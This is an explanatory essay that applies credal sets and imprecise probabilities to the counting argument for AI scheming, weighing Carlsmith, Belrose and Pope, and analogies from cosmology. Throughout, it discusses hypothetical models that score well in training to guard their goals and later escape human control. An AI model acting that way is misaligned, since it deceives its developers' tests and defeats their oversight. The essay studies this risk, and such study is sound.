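# Imprecise probabilities over AI goals: which conclusions about scheming survive every admissible measure

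## What is the counting argument for scheming, and why does it need a measure over goals?

Scheming is a possible outcome of machine-learning training in which an AI model performs well because doing so will help it gain power later, in service of a goal that extends beyond its training. AI safety researchers worry about scheming because a schemer would also perform well on its developers' tests for bad motives. The counting argument is a theoretical reason to expect schemers. According to the counting argument, far more goals would lead a model to scheme than would lead it to perform well without scheming, so a model that performs well in training is probably a schemer.

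"A great many" and "far fewer" presuppose a way of comparing the sizes of sets of goals, which mathematicians call a measure. People who accept every other part of the argument can still disagree about which measure to use. Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory built for such disagreements. It uses a whole set of probability measures and studies what they have in common. For scheming, the question is which conclusions hold under every measure over goals that someone could reasonably defend.

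### Episodes, goals and schemers

Carlsmith (2023) gives the fullest statement of the argument in *Scheming AIs*, a book-length report. He considers a model that first learns to predict text and then practices tasks, while a reward scores its behavior. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make higher-scoring behavior more probable. This leaves open which goals the model ends up with, if any. Carlsmith assumes that it does have goals, and that it understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.

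An episode, in his sense, is the stretch of time over which training directly pushes a model to care about consequences. Suppose training runs from January 1 to July 1. No update to the model can depend on anything that happens after July 1, so the episode lasts six months at most, and it may be much shorter. It may also differ from the unit a developer finds natural. For example, training a language model to predict each word also favors computation that helps with later words, so the episode is longer than one word, even though a developer might call each predicted word an episode.

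A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after the episode ends. Training does not directly push a model toward such goals, but it can still produce them. If the reward is for gold coins collected within ten minutes, training could produce a model whose goal is to get coins within those ten minutes, or one whose goal is to get as many coins as possible over all time. The two might score equally well.

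The usual explanation for why a model that cares about the distant future would try to score well today is what Carlsmith calls goal-guarding. SGD will change the model if it scores badly, perhaps including its goals, so the model tries to score well so that its goals may survive until it can escape human control and act on them. Carlsmith has doubts about this explanation, because SGD may keep altering the goals of a high-scoring model and the later benefit may be too uncertain to justify the effort. The counting argument nonetheless assumes that this strategy, or some other version of scheming, makes sense for the model.

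Carlsmith sorts high-reward models into four classes, and he runs the gold-coin example through all of them.

| Model class | What it wants for its own sake | Why it collects coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins on the episode | Coins are what it wants |
| Mis-generalized non-training-gamer | Gold things in general on the episode | Coins were the only gold things around |
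| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward on the episode | Coins bring reward |
| Schemer | Paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, among many others | Reward now helps it, or other AIs, gain power later |

The name in the second row comes from "training-gaming", which means knowingly aiming at the reward process itself. Reward-on-the-episode seekers and schemers do this, but training saints and mis-generalized models do not. We could tell a saint from a mis-generalized model by placing gold cupcakes within easier reach than the gold coins. The saint would still go for the coins, while a model that wants gold things would take the cupcakes and lose reward. That model has the wrong goal, but it isn't a schemer because it has no plan that depends on scoring well. A model that wants gold coins over all time is a schemer if it training-games in order to gain power. Carlsmith expects real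 models to mix these types.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the classes in place, Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in four steps:

1. The non-schemer classes need fairly specific goals in order to get high reward. A saint has to value gold coins on the episode, a mis-generalized model has to value something that goes very closely with them, and a reward seeker has to value reward.
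2. The schemer class allows a very wide range of goals, because almost any sufficiently ambitious long-term goal gives the same reason to score well now.
3. In this sense there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

This version of the counting argument covers only goals that survive selection for high reward, and the worry is that goals leading to scheming still outnumber the rest. It therefore already accounts for the easy objection that training does not pick goals at random. Most possible goals would make a model useless at its task, but nobody expects training to produce one of those, just as engineers build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not a car.

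The difficulty is in getting from step 3 to step 4. SGD may favor some models over others that score equally well, a tendency that machine-learning researchers call its inductive biases. Carlsmith uses the name "strict counting argument" for the version that infers the probability in step 4 directly from the majority in step 3, and he considers two ways to justify that inference. The first is to assume that all the high-reward models get the same reward and are equally favored by the inductive biases, so that SGD is equally likely to select any of them. He doubts that this is a good approximation, because the classes differ in ways that might affect which models SGD selects. Schemers, for instance, have to use computation to work out whether to play along and when to stop.

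Alternatively, one could admit that SGD has favorites, plead ignorance about which they are, and treat every individual model as equally likely to be one. But SGD may favor a whole class, and someone who does not know which class it favors has an equally good excuse for spreading probability evenly over the classes. The number of models inside each class then matters much less. (Carlsmith compares this to guessing where a man ate from the number of restaurants of each cuisine, without knowing which cuisine he likes.)

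So Carlsmith does not endorse the strict version. He relies instead on a "hazy counting argument": there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some strong additional reason to think training would avoid them all. The number of schemer goals still matters to this argument. A model could in principle chase reward because it wants its developers to get raises, but Carlsmith would not give that possibility comparable weight, because so few goals lead to it.

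He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal". It blends a count of individual goals with agnosticism about classes, without a rule for how much each should contribute. He would like someone to split it into parts that can be examined separately. He also wonders whether he finds the argument compelling partly because the people around him take scheming seriously. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better-than-human model that developers train by standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. He says this number comes from his gut, and it reflects other considerations for and against scheming as well as the count.

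### From a count to a measure

In a footnote to step 3, Carlsmith concedes that the word "more" is imprecise. The space of possible goals is not well defined and seems, in the abstract, to be infinite, so it needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'".

Counting goals fails when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose an episode lasts ten minutes and the possible goals are "collect as much gold as possible within *t* minutes", one for each positive number *t*. Infinitely many of these goals end within the episode, and infinitely many extend beyond it. The two sets are the same size in the set theorist's sense, because their members can be paired off with none left over, so neither kind of goal is in the majority.

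A measure gives each set of goals a size, and the combined size of sets with no goals in common is the sum of their sizes. If the whole space has size 1, the measure is a probability measure. A goal measure is a probability measure over the goals that a trained model might have. If *H* is the set of goals that earn high reward and *S* is the part of *H* that makes a model a schemer, then under a goal measure μ, the probability that a high-reward model is a schemer is μ(*S*)/μ(*H*). The strict argument needs this fraction to be above one half, but steps 1 and 2 don't determine which μ to use.

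Carlsmith correctly adds that a real computer can hold only finitely many settings of a network's parameters, so a literal count is possible. But using that count still means choosing a measure over goals. Different settings can implement the same function, so counting settings equally weights each goal by the number of settings that would produce it. SGD may or may not favor goals in those proportions.

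The choice of measure can reverse the answer even when the list of goals is short and finite. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sixteen goals earn high reward in the gold-coin training. One belongs to a training saint (gold coins on the episode), two to mis-generalized models (gold things, and gold round things), one to a reward seeker, and twelve to schemers (paperclips over all time, staples over all time, and so on). A measure that gives each goal equal probability gives schemers 12/16, or 75 percent. A measure that gives each of the four classes equal probability, then divides each class's share evenly among its goals, gives schemers 25 percent. Both are valid measures over the same sixteen goals. The first suits someone who sees no reason to favor any goal over another, and the second suits someone who thinks that SGD's biases operate on whole classes.

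Giving every goal equal weight doesn't help either, because the list of goals depends on how finely one describes them. I counted reward seeking as a single goal only because I didn't specify exactly what the reward is.

 

Carlsmith notes that reward seekers may care about sensor readings, evaluators' ratings or numbers in a database. They may also care about the reward they actually receive or the reward they would receive if someone evaluated the episode, and about a reward process that stays fixed or one that can change. Combining these distinctions splits one goal on the list into twelve. Schemer goals then make up 12 of 27, or 44 percent, and are no longer the majority. Schemer goals can be subdivided too, since paperclips can be steel or brass. Whether they are the majority therefore depends on how finely one describes each side, and the premises do not settle that.

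### The charge of indifference

The strict counting argument turns counts into probabilities using the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every outcome of a process when there is no reason to think some are favored over others. Belrose and Pope (2024) attack this step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that the same reasoning would imply, falsely, that neural networks merely memorize their training data, and they blame the principle for the failure of both arguments.

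Belrose and Pope argue that the principle of indifference seems to work for coins and dice only because people design or choose them to land evenly. Even then, it fails under a finer description of the outcomes. A falling die turns about three axes, and if every resting orientation were equally probable, dice would often come to rest on a corner. The principle also fails under a coarser description, since any event either happens or does not, which would make every event 50 percent likely. They also cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord in a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one spreads probability evenly over the chord's endpoints, its distance from the center or its midpoint.

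The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed repairing the principle of indifference by applying it only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope do not accept this repair, and they argue that the counting argument would fail even with it. In their view, a model's "goal" is a summary of its patterns of behavior, so the behavior explains the goal, and indifference should not be applied to goals. This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that advanced models will represent their goals explicitly and plan from them.

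Against the strict argument the charge seems to me

 

decisive, as the sixteen goals already suggest. Whether it reaches the hazy argument is less clear. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader protests that Carlsmith explains the strict version without endorsing it. Belrose and Pope reply that the two differ little in structure, since both bring in a roughly uniform distribution over the results of training, and that the strict one at least specifies what it is uniform over. They are right that "lots of ways" has no definite meaning until someone says how to individuate the ways. But the hazy argument does not need all the ways to be equally probable. It needs only that their combined probability is not tiny.

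Belrose and Pope conclude that we should assign the spontaneous emergence of scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Rejecting indifference removes an argument that scheming is probable, but it doesn't show that scheming is improbable. Their low estimate therefore has to rest on their claims about inductive biases. One such claim is that networks favor functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must switch its behavior sharply on a subtle cue. These claims are reasons to adopt a particular kind of goal measure, and they need their own defense.

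One response is to pick a measure and defend it, as a commenter in the same discussion does with the universal prior from the theory of computation. If every bit of a program for a general-purpose computer is chosen by a fair coin toss, a particular program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs get most of the weight. A critic objects that such a strong preference for short programs is a substantive assumption, not indifference. The defender answers that the indifference is over the bits. Both descriptions are accurate, which supports the complaint that indifference depends on what one is indifferent over. It also remains an open question whether we can learn much about neural networks from a measure on computer programs.

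Another response is to drop the argument, as Belrose and Pope do, and look for other evidence about scheming. That avoids the arbitrary choice, but it also discards whatever is right in Carlsmith's idea that a hypothesis that could come true in many ways deserves more attention than one that could come true in only a few.

The remaining response is to keep many measures and look for conclusions that hold under all of them. A commenter on the GreaterWrong copy of Belrose and Pope's essay comes close to this, granting that one always needs some measure but claiming that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable one. That claim is about misalignment in general, and nobody seems to have published the corresponding calculation for scheming. In the invented example, "a high-reward model is probably a schemer" is true under one measure and false under the other, while "the probability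 of scheming is at least 25 percent" is true under both. So the strict conclusion fails there, but something like the hazy one holds. A third measure that put nearly all its weight on the training saint would make the hazy conclusion fail too.

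## What does it mean to hold a set of measures instead of one?

Someone who has no good reason to discard either of the two measures in the sixteen-goal example can keep both. The two then form a credal set, which is the set of all goal measures a person considers compatible with the evidence. (The name comes from "credence", the philosophers' word for a degree of belief.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the approach as a slight modification of standard probability theory. Every member of the set is an ordinary probability measure.

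The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any member of the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. In the example, scheming has a lower probability of 25 percent and an upper probability of 75 percent. An infinite set may have no smallest or largest value, so the formal definitions use the infimum and supremum. A claim is robust if it is true under every member of the set, as "the probability of scheming is at least 25 percent" is in the example.

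Every member divides a total of 1 between scheming and its absence, so whichever member gives the most to schemers gives the least to non-schemers. For any claim X, therefore,

upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X.

Because of this relation, called conjugacy, anyone who wants to show that scheming is improbable has to show that every admissible measure gives non-schemers a large share.

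### A committee of measures

The philosopher James Joyce, who credits the idea to Adam Elga, pictures a credal set as a committee. Each member has a precise opinion about everything, and all the members accept the same evidence. The committee represents the beliefs of one person, who holds only the opinions that all the members share. Mahtani points out in the handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* that some questions about such a person's beliefs have no answer. If the members disagree about whether schemers are more probable than training saints, the person doesn't consider schemers more probable, less probable or equally probable.

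When new evidence arrives, each member conditions on it separately, by the usual rule, and the results make up the new set. Members that gave the evidence zero probability drop out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three goals earn high reward in the gold-coin training. Gold coins on the episode is a training saint's goal, and paperclips over all time and staples over all time are schemers' goals. Here are three measures over them:

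| Measure | Gold coins | Paperclips | Staples | Scheming (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Now suppose a test result is twice as probable for a schemer as for a non-schemer under all three measures. The odds of scheming then double under each measure. The probability rises from 30 to 46 percent under A, from 90 to 95 under B and from 50 to 67 under C, so the interval moves from 30–90 percent to 46–95 percent.

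An interval leaves out part of the belief. In the set that contains only A and B, the probability of paperclips ranges from 20 to 60 percent and that of staples from 10 to 30 percent. These intervals overlap, so they alone don't determine which goal is more probable, yet A and B both make paperclips exactly twice as probable as staples. Adding C to the set changes no interval, either for a single goal or for any combination of goals, but the measures no longer all agree on that ratio.

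The two sets can give different answers once we learn something new. Suppose we learn that the model is a schemer, but not which kind. A and B then both give paperclips a probability of two thirds, while C gives 40 percent. The smaller set therefore gives an exact answer and the larger one gives an interval from 40 percent to two thirds, although both sets began with the same interval for every claim. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against identifying a belief with its interval.

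### Why a single number may claim too much

One coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and we know nothing about another except that it may be biased. A single measure will usually give heads a probability of one half for both. For the first coin, this is based on the hundred tosses, but for the second it is based only on having no reason to prefer heads to tails. Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is even in both cases, from its weight, which is much greater for the first coin. A credal set can represent this difference by giving heads a probability of exactly one half for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second.

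A 50 percent probability of scheming might come from a thousand training runs, half of which produced schemers, or from someone who had no idea and picked the midpoint.

Defenders of single measures reply that they can also tell the coins apart, by looking at how the probabilities respond to evidence. Someone who starts with an even spread over all possible biases of the second coin will raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing it land heads once, while one more toss of the first coin would hardly change the probability for that coin. The reply is right that the conditional probabilities contain the information about weight. But many people would rather bet on the first coin than on the second, and a theory that values bets only by expected payoff treats the two bets as equal.

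The width of an interval isn't a reliable measure of the weight of evidence either. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about which way a coin is biased, we have more evidence than before they spoke, but we may still want a wide interval.

Joyce thinks imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The philosopher Isaac Levi writes that on some evidence a precise judgment would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Elga quotes both remarks in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, but disagrees with them because of how imprecise credences fare in sequences of bets. The premises of the counting argument fit Joyce's description well, since they are evidence of a sort but don't settle which measure to use.

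Levi also argues that one person can be conflicted in the way a group can. Someone may be drawn both to counting individual goals and to counting model classes, with no way to decide between them, and a set of measures keeps both. The statistician Peter Walley gives a third reason, which is that we can't expect even clever and thorough reasoning to reveal a most probable hypothesis when we have little or no information. If he is right, thinking more about the space of goals won't give us the correct measure unless we also use information about how training works.

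A single measure may also be unable to suspend judgment at all, according to an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Jacob Chandler. He considers a quantity and its reciprocal. Suppose, for example, we know only that a model's goal reaches between one and ten months ahead, and that the episode lasts five months. Spreading probability evenly over the reach gives a 56 percent probability that the goal extends beyond the episode. But we could describe the same goals by how quickly the model's concern for the future fades. If the fading rate is one divided by the reach, it lies between 0.1 and 1 per month, and spreading probability evenly over that rate gives only 11 percent. A measure that is neutral about one description is therefore not neutral about the other, but a credal set can contain both measures.

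Philosophers who accept imprecise credences disagree about whether they are ever required. Joyce holds that we are irrational if our credences are sharper than the evidence justifies. Others, as Mahtani explains, permit imprecise credences but never require them. If the evidence about scheming is as unspecific as it seems, Joyce's view implies that nobody should hold exactly Carlsmith's credence of 25 percent. On the permissive view, Carlsmith may hold it, but someone else with the same evidence may reasonably hold a different exact credence or an imprecise one.

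### A true distribution, or no single credence

Walley distinguishes cases where a correct probability exists but is unknown from cases of indeterminacy, where the evidence does not single out any probability. A credal set can represent either, but it means something different in each case.

The correct probability of scheming could be a frequency. If developers trained a very large number of models with the same architecture, training procedure and data, varying the initial parameters and the order of the data at random, some fraction of the high-reward models would be schemers. Training would have produced a true distribution over goals, and the members of the credal set would be candidates for it. Working with the set is then a sensitivity analysis, in which we repeat the calculation with each candidate and check whether the conclusion still holds. If the true distribution is among the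 candidates and the interval runs from 25 to 75 percent, the true fraction of schemers is within that interval.

This makes the dispute over scheming a factual one. Carlsmith's 25 percent and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent cannot both be close to the truth about the same training process. Research on the inductive biases of SGD could show that some candidates are wrong, and the interval would shrink. Because the question is factual, a measure belongs in the set only if SGD might produce goals in roughly the proportions it assigns. An even spread over goals doesn't qualify just because it is mathematically natural.

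The idea of a true distribution has difficulties, though. The frequency depends on the training setup, and Carlsmith's estimate covers a broad range of future setups that nobody has specified in detail. We would also need to settle which trained models count as having a given goal. If a goal is only a summary of behavior, as Belrose and Pope believe, there may be borderline models that we can't clearly classify as schemers or as anything else.

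Under indeterminacy, each measure in the set is a precise opinion that goes beyond the evidence in its own way, and the evidence supports only what the measures have in common. An interval from 25 to 75 percent then means that the evidence justifies at least 25 percent confidence in scheming and at least 25 percent confidence in its absence, but doesn't determine how to divide the remaining 50 percent. The interval is not an error bar, because there is no hidden correct probability for the measures to estimate. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that a high-reward model is probably a schemer or the claim that it probably isn't.

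Indeterminacy is possible even when there is a true distribution. The coin of unknown bias has a definite chance of landing heads, but Joyce still recommends an imprecise credence about the next toss because we know nothing about that chance. Scheming may well be similar, in that there could be a fact about how often a particular setup produces schemers even though our present evidence doesn't support any single credence about it. This seems the most natural way to understand Carlsmith's hesitation between counting goals and counting classes. He is unsure what SGD favors, which is a matter of fact, and he also lacks a rule for turning that uncertainty into a number.

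### Why not average the measures?

The main rival to a credal set is to assign each measure a weight and take the average. If *w*(μ) is the weight on measure μ, and the weights add up to 1, the probability of scheming becomes

*p*\*(scheming) = Σ *w*(μ) × μ(scheming).

Taking a weighted average of the measures is standard practice in Bayesian statistics, where it is called a hierarchical model. It uses every measure in the set and produces a single number. In the sixteen-goal example, equal weights on the two measures give scheming a probability of 50 percent.

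But the weights are themselves a measure over measures, which somebody has to choose. If the measure that treats all goals equally gets weight *w*, the average probability of scheming is 25 percent plus *w* times 50 percentage points, so we can get any answer between 25 and 75 percent by choosing *w*. Equal weights are no more neutral here than they were for goals, because the result again depends on how finely we divide the options. If we replace the class-based measure with two slight variants of it, each giving scheming about 25 percent, equal weights on the three measures lower the average from 50 to about 42 percent.

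Sometimes we do have evidence about the weights. In an example of Joyce's that Mahtani reports, a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8. If that is all we know, Joyce says, our credence should cover the whole range. But if we also know that the coin was drawn at random from a bag in which every coin biased toward heads had a partner equally biased toward tails, Joyce permits a credence of exactly one half. The contents of the bag give us a measure over the possible chances, which we can reasonably use to average them. For scheming, we would need to know how often training processes produce each goal distribution, and without that knowledge the weights are a further guess.

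The forum post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* uses mathematics to look for a neutral measure over measures in a closely related setting. It responds to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which tries to show that an ideal agent would seek power under most goals. That paper represents goals as reward functions, which assign a reward to every state of an environment. It defines the power of a state as roughly the average value an ideal agent could obtain from it, over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The result depends heavily on that distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single function that rewards only one state, that state gets the maximum power.

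The paper's remedy is to shuffle the rewards among the states and check that the inequality holds for the majority of the shuffled distributions. The post argues that this isn't what anyone means by "most", and proposes a broad, uninformative prior over the distributions instead. It first proves that the set of distributions under which one state has more power than another is measurable, so a prior would assign it a probability. It then tries two priors.

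The first attempt lifts the uniform distribution over reward functions to a distribution over distributions. We draw a reward function uniformly at random and form the distribution concentrated on it. But every distribution we draw then puts all its probability on a single function, and averaging them gives back the uniform distribution we started with. With our three goals, lifting equal weights gives a one-third chance each to "certainly gold coins", "certainly paperclips" and "certainly staples", which average to one third for each goal.

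The second attempt uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way of generating random distributions around a chosen center. The author centers it on the uniform distribution, so the average is again uniform, and acknowledges that the choice of center determines this result. The process also generates only discrete distributions, so it leaves out many that the author wanted to include.

The author calls both attempts unsuccessful because they make the uniform distribution too central and do not cover the full range of distributions. A deeper obstacle is that infinite-dimensional spaces have no equivalent of the ordinary uniform measure. In the comments, the author explains this with a cube whose sides have length 1. If we halve every side, the smaller cube has half the total in one dimension, a quarter in two and an eighth in three, and its share goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows.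 The author is still optimistic that a good prior exists, perhaps one that treats suitably equivalent reward functions as the same or that uses something other than a uniform measure. Such a prior may exist, but it would depend on a judgment about which differences between goals matter.

Averaging the measures can also destroy independence that every measure in the set agrees on. Suppose developers train two models separately. One measure gives each model a probability of 1/3 of being a schemer, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the two outcomes as independent. With equal weights, the averaged measure gives each model a probability of 1/2. Independence would then require a probability of 1/4 that both are schemers, but the averaged measure gives 5/18, or about 28 percent. Someone who believes in a true distribution can endorse this result. If the first model turns out to be a schemer,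 that is evidence for the 2/3 measure, so the second model should seem more likely to be one too. If neither measure is a candidate for the truth, it's harder to explain what the first model's scheming would be evidence of.

The precise Bayesian can also reply that we need a best guess anyway. A developer must either release a model or hold it back, and whoever releases it acts as though scheming is unlikely enough for the benefits to justify the risk. The philosopher Jon Williamson, who favors a single probability, adds that choosing a set is arbitrary too. If we can't justify one exact probability, we can hardly justify the exact boundaries of a set, and then we seem to need sets of sets, and so on, a regress he calls the "uncertainty escalator".

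The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, and that some purposes require a set of measures. One such purpose is explaining a well-known pattern of bets. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference requires blue to be less probable than red and the second requires it to be more probable, so no single measure, including an average of several, can justify both. A set of measures whose probabilities for blue run from zero to two thirds can justify both when combined with a dislike of unknown odds.

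Mark Kaplan points out that if someone forces us to name a number and we say 80 percent, our answer doesn't show that we had a reason to choose it. That seems right, but we still need a guess for practical purposes. Aidan Lyon has proposed keeping the set of measures and marking one as the best guess. For scheming, this would at least make clear which part of an estimate comes from the evidence and which part comes from the need to give a number.

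### A precedent in cosmology

In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) finds arguments about the universe that, like the counting argument, draw confident conclusions from indifference. He objects that using a single probability measure conflates a lack of support for a claim with support for its negation, and he concludes that we need a different logic of induction. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, accepts much of this objection but thinks that credal sets can meet most of it.

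His opening example concerns the number of words in *The Tempest*. If we think 20,000 different lengths are equally plausible, a uniform measure gives a probability of 1/20,000 that the play has exactly 16,633 words. We would also give a very low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a 1956 film, but we have strong evidence against that claim and none against the first. Similarly, the equal-weight measure over sixteen goals gives the training saint a probability of about 6 percent because there are many competing goals, not because anyone has produced evidence against saints.

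In a companion paper, *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), Benétreau-Dupin applies credal sets to the physicist Richard Gott's version of the Doomsday argument. Let *r* be your birth rank among all humans and *N* the number of humans who will ever be born. Gott treats every rank as equally probable, so each has probability 1/*N*, and he uses a prior for *N* proportional to 1/*N*. Bayes's theorem then gives a density of *r*/*N*² for values of *N* above *r*, so the probability that *N* exceeds 20*r* is 5 percent. If about 100 billion humans have been born so far, we can be 95 percent confident that the total will be at most two trillion. Someone who denies that our rank is typical, and assumes instead that we come early in human history, still gets a prediction, though a different one.

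Benétreau-Dupin replaces the prior with a set of priors that all decrease toward zero, some as slowly as you like. Each prior still yields a 95 percent bound on *N*, but no single bound holds for all of them, so the prediction no longer follows.

The formula he uses to illustrate this doesn't produce the result. His priors are proportional to 1/*N*^γ, with γ greater than 1, and the same steps give a 95 percent bound of *r* × 20^(1/γ). This is always less than 20*r*, so Gott's conclusion would be robust under that family. To remove it, we need flatter priors. A prior that is nearly level up to 10²⁰ times *r* and then drops away has a bound of about 10¹⁹ times *r*, and we can raise the bound without limit by moving the drop further out. His general description of the set does admit such priors. But the example shows that whether replacing one measure with many removes a confident conclusion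 depends on which measures we include.

His second puzzle is about the energy density of empty space. Particle physics suggests a value about 120 orders of magnitude larger than the observed one. The physicist Steven Weinberg and his collaborators assumed a uniform prior over the values that would allow life, weighted each value by the number of galaxies it would produce, and predicted a value within a few orders of magnitude of the observed one. Many physicists took this as a success for the method. Benétreau-Dupin instead uses a set of priors in which each value is favored by some priors and not by others. He then adopts a strict rule, interval dominance, under which one hypothesis beats another only if its lowest value across the set is above the other's highest. Under this rule, the observed energy density does not support Weinberg's explanation. He concedes that the rule may be too coarse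 for most purposes. Under milder rules, a suitable set of priors weakens the support but does not necessarily remove it.

The parallel with scheming is clearest in a small credal set from *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*. The set has three members, each of which gives 90 percent to a different one of three hypotheses and 5 percent to each of the others. Suppose the hypotheses are our three goals. A uniform measure gives each goal one third, so scheming gets two thirds, which is a simple version of the strict counting argument. Benétreau-Dupin's set treats the goals just as evenly, but it gives scheming an interval from 10 to 95 percent. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the model is probably a schemer, or the conclusion that it probably isn't.

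The remaining floor of 10 percent doesn't support the hazy argument. The floor exists because every member gives each goal at least 5 percent and two of the goals are schemers' goals. Benétreau-Dupin deliberately excludes some measures, because we could never learn anything from evidence if the set included them all. Learning requires some floor, but his argument doesn't determine how high it should be.

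## Which measures over goals belong in the set?

A measure belongs in the set if SGD might produce goals in roughly the proportions it assigns. Nobody knows enough about SGD to check every possible measure this way, so people define the set by a rule, such as "every measure close to this baseline". Each rule relies on its own assumptions about training.

To keep the definitions short, all the measures below cover only high-reward goals. The probability of scheming under such a measure is the total it assigns to schemers' goals.

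### Counting restaurants and counting cuisines

The sixteen-goal example supplied two candidate measures, one that spreads probability evenly over goals and one that spreads it evenly over model classes. Carlsmith's restaurant example shows why there is a case for both. Bob has eaten out, and we don't know whether he prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. His area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he may just go to a Mexican restaurant anyway. Our ignorance of his taste is one reason to give each cuisine the same probability. The number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because a larger group varies more in quality and is more likely to contain an outstanding one.

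A small model without the Thai food shows when each count is appropriate. There are ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant. Bob scores each restaurant by adding how much he likes its cuisine to how good the restaurant is, and he eats at the one with the highest score. We have no idea which cuisine he prefers or which restaurants are good. If the restaurants vary in quality much more than Bob's liking for the two cuisines varies, each of the eleven is about equally likely to score highest, and the probability that he ate Chinese food is close to 10/11, or 91 percent. If the cuisine matters much more to him than the restaurant, the probability is close to 50 percent.

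When we apply the model to training, SGD takes Bob's place. SGD may be more likely to produce some classes of goals than others, and also some goals than others within the same class, for example because a network can represent paperclips more easily than staples. We don't know which of these biases is stronger, so there is a case for including both ways of counting in the set.

But both answers about Bob are averages over things we don't know. If he loves Mexican food, he almost never eats Chinese, and neither 50 nor 91 percent describes his habits. A training process strongly biased toward one class would likewise produce mostly that class. If the set is meant to contain candidates for the true distribution over goals, it has to include some lopsided measures as well as the two even ones.

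### Five candidate sets

The table defines five sets. In it, μ₀ is the baseline measure, *g* and *g*′ are any two goals, and ε and *k* are numbers that someone has to choose.

| Set | Members | Assumption about training |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous set | Every measure | None |
| Named measures | A short list: even over goals, even over classes, weighted by simplicity, weighted by speed | One of the listed hypotheses is roughly right |
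| Contamination class | (1−ε)μ₀ + εν, for every measure ν | The baseline accounts for at least a share 1−ε of the outcomes |
| Density-ratio class | Every μ for which μ(*g*)/μ(*g*′) is between 1/*k* and *k* times μ₀(*g*)/μ₀(*g*′) | SGD's preference between two goals never departs from the baseline by more than a factor *k* |
| Symmetric measures | Every μ that stays the same when certain goals swap places | SGD treats those goals alike |

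The vacuous set includes a measure that assigns probability 1 to the training saint and another that assigns probability 1 to staples. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that this set suits complete ignorance. If someone asks how probable B is given A, and we don't know what either letter stands for, we can't rule out any answer. Evidence couldn't help us do so, because the vacuous set stays vacuous when we update it. Bradley contrasts this with structured ignorance, in which we know how the possibilities relate to one another but still lack some fact, such as a coin's bias. Our ignorance about scheming is structured. We know what the goals are and how SGD works, and we have seen many trained networks, so we have some basis for leaving measures out.

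At the other extreme, the set could contain only named measures, such as simplicity and speed. Carlsmith discusses these two informally, as properties that SGD might select for. We can turn simplicity into a measure by giving a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, as the universal prior does for programs. For speed, we can replace ℓ with a penalty for the computation that a model with that goal has to do. The numbers in the following examples are invented. If each of the twelve schemer goals takes two bits fewer to describe than each of the four others, it gets four times the weight under the simplicity measure, and the probability of scheming is 48/52, or 92 percent. If the extra reasoning that schemers do gives each of their goals one sixteenth the weight of each other goal under the speed measure, the probability is 16 percent.

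A short list contains only the hypotheses people happen to have thought of, and it's easy to think of another. Mark Xu, for example, counts the things that one model tries to achieve. A capable model pursues many things as means to something else, so most of what it pursues is not its final goal. By this count, if we find a model pursuing reward, reward is probably a means. That differs from both even measures, and the list gives us no basis for deciding whether to add it.

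A contamination class handles unforeseen hypotheses better. It keeps a fraction 1−ε of the baseline measure and lets the remaining probability go anywhere, even to a single goal. We could read ε as the probability we reserve for hypotheses we have overlooked.

The set can be much wider if we mix in the unknown measure ν before selecting for high reward rather than after. Suppose the baseline covers all goals and puts only 1 percent of its weight on high-reward ones, and suppose ε is 10 percent. The unknown measure might put all its weight on high-reward goals. When we discard the low-reward goals, 0.1 of the original total remains from ν and only 0.009 from the baseline, so the share that ν can assign to any high-reward goal rises from 10 to 92 percent. Applying a modest ε to the whole space of goals therefore produces a nearly vacuous set, so it is better to apply ε directly to high-reward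 goals.

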